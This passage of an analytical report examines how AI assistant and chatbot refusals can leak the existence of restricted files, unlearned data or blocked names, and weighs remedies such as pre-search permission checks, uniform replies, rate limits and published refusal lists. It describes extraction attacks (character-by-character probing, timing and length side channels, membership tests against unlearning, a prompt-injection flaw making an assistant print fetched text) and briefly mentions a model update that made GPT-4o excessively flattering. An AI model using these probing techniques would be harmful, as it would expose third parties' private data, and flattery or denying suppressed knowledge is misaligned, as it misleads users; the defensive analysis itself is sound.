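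Suppose an employee thinks their company is about to buy a competitor, and asks the office assistant for the merger file on each of 40 firms. The assistant replies "no such file" for 39 of them and "you do not have access to the merger file" for Harlow Foods. The employee can't read the file, but now knows which firm the company plans to buy.

A language model might sometimes mix up the two replies, but the employee could check by asking about other documents that a merger would produce, such as a board paper or a valuation.

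If the assistant said "I found nothing you can open" in both cases, the reply would depend only on files the employee can already see. It would be a simulatable refusal and would reveal nothing about the other files.

Website operators face the same choice. A web server can return code 403, meaning it refuses access, or 404, meaning it found nothing. MDN's *403 Forbidden*, a reference page for web developers, says a site may send 404 instead of 403 to avoid acknowledging that something exists. GitHub's *Troubleshooting the REST API* says the company does this for private repositories, which hold code that isn't public.

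This can confuse people who are allowed to see the code. If a programmer's access token has expired, GitHub reports that their own project can't be found. GitHub's documentation lists many things to check, from the token's permissions to typos in the address.

The protection also depends on every page following the rule. Bitbucket, another code-hosting site, used to return a 404 for a repository that didn't exist and a login page for a private one. Anyone could use the difference to find out which private repositories existed, until Bitbucket fixed the bug.

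### Leaks in workplace software

The clearest workplace case involved ServiceNow, which large companies use to manage IT requests, staff records and customer service. It didn't involve an AI assistant. According to *Count(er) Strike* (2025), a report by the data security company Varonis, ServiceNow refused access in two ways. Users without the required role saw only a message that security rules prevented access. Users who failed a later check, such as one on the data itself, saw how many records matched their search, with a note that security rules had removed some from view.

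Users could also filter their searches. They could read a field one character at a time by asking how many hidden records started with "a", then "ab", and so on. Recovering a ten-character password of letters and digits this way would take at most 620 queries, while guessing the whole password could take up to 62^10 attempts, or about 800 quadrillion.

An attacker needed only a basic account, and at some companies anyone could register for one. NVD's *CVE-2025-3648*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, says that some settings exposed data even to people who hadn't logged in. Varonis reported the problem in February 2024, and ServiceNow released a security update in May 2025. Varonis knows of no attacks before the update. Companies can now restrict this kind of search and hide the message about removed records. An AI assistant that told users how many files it had left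 out could leak information in the same way.

Microsoft's Copilot has given a reply much like the one about the merger file. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a test in which the writer sent an email about a fictitious "Project Bunny", labeled it confidential and asked Copilot Chat about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the content. This revealed nothing new to the writer, who already knew the email existed.

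Microsoft says that files blocked by such a label can still appear in Copilot's citations, although Copilot doesn't use their content. But Copilot only shows users files they already have permission to open. The label limits what Copilot can do with a file, not who can read it, so a refusal based on the label should be harmless as long as the permission check works.

An assistant's check of file permissions has failed at least once. Goldberg reports in *How We Discovered an Attack in Copilot's File Permissions* that Copilot would still describe a file's contents after a user had lost access to the file, probably because Copilot received permission changes late. Goldberg's company, Knostic, sells protection against such leaks. It says Microsoft has fixed this one. There seems to be no public report of anyone using an AI assistant's refusals to work out which restricted files exist.

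Systems can avoid the merger-file problem by checking permissions before they search. *Position* (2025) proposes letting a model draw only on content that everyone in the conversation is authorized to see. Microsoft uses this method in Copilot Tuning. In a test described in *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), database rules cut leaks between customers from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. Permission checks can't stop the five-question attack on a public chatbot, though, because the chatbot has to search its private store for everyone who asks.

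## How can AI systems refuse without leaking, and what do users lose?

An AI system can refuse without leaking if its reply would be the same whatever the hidden data contained. Office assistants can come close to this by checking a user's permissions before they search. This is much harder for a public chatbot, which searches its private store for everyone, and for a model that has already learned the data. No defense researchers have tested on these two kinds of system fully stops the leak. Most remedies also make replies vaguer, so users find it harder to correct a mistake or to know where else to ask.

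### Deciding from the question alone

A system can apply a fixed public rule to the user's words and refuse before it looks anything up. This simulatable refusal protects any data the system would otherwise have consulted, such as private files, customer records or an index of copyrighted text. If an office assistant declined every question about mergers, the employee with 40 company names would get 40 identical refusals.

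The assistant would also decline to summarize a merger reported in that morning's newspaper. The rule has to be this broad because it can't depend on which mergers are secret.

The refusal also has to come before any private text reaches the model. In the earlier experiment with protected values, just over half of the leaks came from models that quoted the value while refusing to reveal it. If a program sends a prewritten refusal before retrieving any private text, that refusal can't contain a secret.

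This remedy does nothing for a hidden list of names or topics, because there the rule is the secret.

### Checking permissions before the search

If the retriever searches only the documents a user may open, forbidden files can't affect the reply because the system never reads them. That reasoning is stronger than the one test mentioned earlier, which found no leaks between customers in 1,000 queries, down from a rate of 0.2%. The difference is only about two leaks, and a system that leaked 0.3% of the time would still pass such a test one time in 20.

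Forbidden files can still affect search results through shared statistics. Many search programs give extra weight to words that are rare across the whole collection. If the program counts the words in every file, a confidential memo that mentions Harlow Foods 50 times could change the order of the files an ordinary employee sees. This is a theoretical risk for office search, but Debenedetti and colleagues found a related leak in tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Developers often build tokenizers from statistics of the training data, and an attacker can use the tokenizer to recover rare words from that data. A careful developer would therefore compute search statistics separately for each group of users, and keep saved answers and summaries separate too.

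Permission checks don't help a public chatbot. None of the defenses that Nguyen and colleagues tested was a practical way to stop their five-question attack. Careful refusals also fail if an attacker can trick the assistant into printing the text it fetched, which they say happened with CamoLeak, a flaw in GitHub Copilot Chat.

The surest remedy is to leave sensitive documents out of the data the AI system can search. A clinic could give its chatbot general medical guidance and keep patient records in a system that requires a login. But the chatbot then couldn't explain a patient's own test results.

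### Giving every refusal the same wording and timing

An assistant can give the same reply for missing files, forbidden files and blocked subjects. This hides the reason for a refusal but not the refusal itself. If a company chatbot describes the careers of 499 employees and gives a bland refusal for one, the refusal still reveals that the chatbot treats that employee differently.

Varying the wording of refusals is unlikely to help either. Au and colleagues point out that their search scores the meaning of a reply as well as its phrasing, and adds up evidence over many replies, though they did not test this defense. An attacker can also ask for a clear signal. One attack prompt that Nguyen and colleagues reproduce ends by requesting "Yes", "No" or "I don't know".

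Timing needs the same care. Debenedetti and colleagues compare leaks from AI filters to older attacks on encryption, which used error messages or timing even though the encryption itself was sound. Suppose an assistant takes 50 milliseconds longer to refuse a forbidden file than a missing one, and its reply times otherwise vary with a standard deviation of 200 milliseconds. If an attacker averages *n* replies for each kind of file, the standard error of the difference is

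200 × √(2 ÷ *n*)

With 200 replies of each kind, that comes to 20 milliseconds, so the 50-millisecond gap will usually show. Adding random delays that double the variation means the attacker needs four times as many replies, but it doesn't remove the gap. Holding every reply until a fixed time, such as two seconds, would remove it, but everyone would have to wait that long, and the method fails whenever a search takes longer.

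Reply length can also leak information. Nguyen and colleagues describe an attack called BudgetLeak-Z, which changes the maximum length of replies and looks for differences in how the system behaves. They class it among attacks that need more access than an ordinary user has.

### Adding randomness

As with a database auditor, random refusals hide the ones that leak data only if the system also refuses nearly every harmless question. Randomness inside a training-data filter has similar limits. Suppose a developer's filter finds exact duplicates and keeps one copy at random. An attacker who wants to know whether a certain picture is in the data plants a copy of it with the wrong label. The filter removes the planted copy half the time if the picture is already there, and never if it isn't. An attacker who can tell whether the planted copy was removed will miss half of the pictures that are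 there, but any removal proves that the picture was in the data.

The random choice helps much less against an attacker who plants many near-copies, as in the experiment with 256 images, because nearly all of them disappear together. Debenedetti and colleagues expect that training on a random sample of the data might likewise defeat an attack that relies on one planted copy but wouldn't be enough against many.

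### Counting every component in the privacy guarantee

Differentially private training covers only the model, so a developer who wants to promise privacy for a whole product also has to account for the software that removes duplicates, the tokenizer and the output filter.

If training and a filter each have a guarantee with ε = 1, together they have ε = 2, and an outsider could multiply their odds by up to 7.4 instead of 2.7. The standard guarantee weakens further, from ε to about *k*ε, when one example can change *k* others before training starts. With 256 planted images and ε = 1, the formal limit on the change in odds is e^256, a 112-digit number that is too large to offer any practical protection. The leak measured in that experiment was far smaller, with an ε of at least 7.5, but this is a lower bound, so a developer can't use it to promise users that the leak will stay below a given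 level.

One repair would be to remove duplicates only within each contributor's files, so that one person's picture can't cause another's to be deleted. But copies that different people posted would then stay in the data, and models are much more likely to memorize repeated text. Debenedetti and colleagues say that guaranteeing the privacy of a whole system is difficult because its parts interact in ways that are hard to predict.

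### Limiting the number of questions

Per-user limits work best against an attacker with a long candidate list and few accounts. The search for a forgotten author took 2,488 questions on average, which one account limited to 100 questions a day would need 25 days to ask. Au and colleagues needed only 868 questions to find a forgotten pair of companies, which would take about nine days. An attacker with 25 accounts could finish either search in a day.

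The same limit would let one account test 20 documents a day with the five-question attack, or three with the 30-question one. That would slow down an attacker mapping a whole document store, but it would barely protect a patient whose record the attacker already has, since five questions are enough to test for it.

Pooling data across accounts could catch this attacker, but a pooled filter can reveal what other users asked, as the image experiment showed. A developer could pool only totals, such as the number of questions from newly opened accounts, which contain nothing about any particular question. Alternatively, staff could review pooled matches later instead of having the filter reject them immediately. An attacker can still observe an account suspension, but it is slow and hard to trace to a single question.

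### Answering as if the model had never seen the data

For unlearned models, Au and colleagues propose a goal they call behavioral indistinguishability, which means that an outsider should not be able to tell reliably from the model's replies whether a question belongs to the forget set. They leave building and testing a method that achieves this to others.

Of the methods attacked, LUNAR comes closest to refusing without leaking. Averaged over the three datasets, the search recovered 78% of the questions LUNAR had removed, against 94% for NPO and 97% for DPO. The search was least effective against LUNAR on Gemma because that model refused questions about the forgotten author much as it refused any other question it couldn't answer. Refusing more broadly was not enough to hide what had been removed, since the search still found the right pair of companies among their neighbors.

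Imitating a model that never saw a person's data is also a flawed goal, because such a model might guess instead of saying "I don't know", as several leading models often do. An unlearned model that copied this behavior exactly would invent birthplaces or illnesses for people who had asked for their data to be deleted. For someone who had complained that a chatbot made up a crime about them, this would be worse than a refusal.

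A better target might be a model that answers "I don't know" about everyone it has little information on. The forgotten person would then be one of many who get that answer. Users would lose some guesses that happen to be right.

### Publishing the list

If a list is public, an outsider has nothing left to harvest. Publishing works for lists of forbidden topics and general rules, but not for lists of patients or people who have asked to be forgotten.

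OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have already signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. According to the encyclopedia article *Model specification (artificial intelligence)*, companies that sign the code's safety chapter must provide a specification that includes the topics they intend a model to refuse. A company may be able to meet this commitment without making the list public.

Hiding how a filter works is probably less useful than it seems. Debenedetti and colleagues assume that attackers know which components a system uses, partly because such details tend to get out. But publishing a filter's threshold does help people evade it, because anyone who knows that it looks for 150 matching characters can ask for 140 at a time.

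Users also can't tell what a given refusal means from published rules alone. The public Model Spec describes how OpenAI intends its models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the document covers the model, not the whole product, and leaves out some internal policy distinctions. So the filter that stopped ChatGPT from writing "David Mayer" could exist without appearing in the Model Spec.

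Models also break their published rules. *SpecEval* (2025) found "significant gaps" between developers' specifications and their models' behavior. It gives the example of an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, which the Model Spec prohibits. So when an auditor finds a refusal that isn't on the published list, the cause may be a secret rule or a training accident.

### Specific or vague?

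A specific refusal is more useful than a vague one to the person who receives it. An employee who learns that their access has expired can renew it. A writer who learns that their name triggers a filter can complain, and someone who learns that a chatbot won't answer their legal question can call a lawyer instead of rewording it. Censorship is also easier to find when a model refuses openly than when it leaves things out without saying so.

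OpenAI makes a similar argument for publishing its rules. It wants people to understand how and why AI treats them as it does, so they can object to unfairness. It also wants them to be able to tell whether a behavior is "a bug or a feature".

Vague refusals mainly protect people who aren't in the conversation. If the reason for a refusal gets out, a patient, a job applicant or a company about to be bought loses something, while the user loses little, so the user's wish for an explanation isn't enough reason to give one. But an AI company can also use vague refusals to hide a political restriction while claiming to protect privacy, and the user can't tell which it is doing.

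I think whether an AI system explains a refusal should depend on whose secret the explanation would expose. If the reason lies entirely in the request, such as a request for malware, explaining it exposes nobody's private information, though it may help the person get around the filter. If the restriction covers a subject and not a person, the company should publish it. Vagueness is easiest to defend when an explanation would identify a third party, but even then an independent auditor could inspect the list of restrictions in confidence.

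A uniform reply can still be useful. Suppose an office assistant fails to retrieve a file 1,000 times in a month. In 900 cases the file doesn't exist, in 80 the user's access has lapsed, and in 20 the file is secret. Giving the specific reason would help users whose access has lapsed, but it would also reveal that the secret files exist. The assistant could instead tell everyone that it found nothing they can open, and that they should check the name or ask the file's owner about access. Users whose access has lapsed would then know what to try, and nobody would learn which files are secret. Some of the users asking for files that don't exist would waste time looking for an owner.

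### What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised

OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values on October 29, 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. An August update had already added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026).

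The edition from a year earlier is more explicit about refusals. OpenAI (2025) tells the model to be open about any instruction it can't fulfill, with an exception for privileged information. If a user probes for confidential instructions, the model should refuse without confirming or denying what they contain, which is close to a simulatable refusal. These rules probably still hold in some form, because Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two editions and judged them "philosophically and practically similar". He also noticed more emphasis in the newer one on not exposing private personal information, which would favor vague refusals about third parties.

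Mowshowitz found OpenAI's "red-line principles" unchanged. In the 2025 edition, these include OpenAI's promise to be transparent with ChatGPT users about the important rules behind the model's behavior and about significant changes to that behavior, such as those made to comply with local laws. This matters because OpenAI can add instructions that users and outside developers may not know about. The promise covers OpenAI's own consumer products. The company encourages developers who build on its models to do the same, but doesn't require it.

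The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, takes a similar position. Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so they can look elsewhere. A business that builds on Claude can't override this. Claude may keep the business's instructions confidential, but Anthropic expects Claude almost never to lie.

Both companies therefore want a refusal to be visible but let the model withhold the reason. Withholding a reason is different from giving a false one. The model can withhold the answer by saying "I can't say whether that file exists," or it can say "I found nothing you can open," which is true whether the file is missing or forbidden. "No such file" is a lie if the file exists, and it may lead the user to give up on a document they could have requested.

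OpenAI seems to give developers more freedom here than Anthropic does. It describes truthfulness as a default that explicit instructions can override, though stronger rules still limit what a developer may order. Anthropic doesn't let businesses override Claude's basic honesty.

"I don't know" is a harder case when it comes from a model that has unlearned data. If the developer retrained the model without the data, the statement is true. But Au and colleagues say unlearning often only suppresses the information, in which case the model is denying knowledge that somebody might still extract. That is hard to reconcile with a promise to be truthful about what the model knows. "I can't help with that" would be more honest, but it would also make it easier to find the person whose data was unlearned.

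### Matching remedies to hidden data

Experiments directly support only the permission check and the ranking of unlearning methods. The other pairings below follow mainly from how each leak works.

| Hidden data | Best-supported remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted files in an office | Search only the files the user may open | Users can't tell a missing file from one they have lost access to |
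| Documents behind a public chatbot | Keep sensitive documents out of the store | The chatbot can't answer from them |
| Training texts that a copied-text filter checks | Check a public index instead of the training data | The filter misses copied text that isn't in the index |
| Training texts that a model has learned | Differentially private training that counts every component | A less accurate model, and a guarantee that is hard to calculate |
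| A forget set | Retrain without the data; among cheaper methods, LUNAR leaked least | Retraining is expensive, and LUNAR still exposed 78% of the forgotten questions |
| Blocked names | Give the same reply for many people who aren't on the list | The system refuses many harmless questions |
| Forbidden topics | Publish the list | The company has to defend it, and users can plan around it |
| Other users' questions | Set limits per user, and don't reject questions because they match someone else's | Attackers can spread their questions over many accounts |
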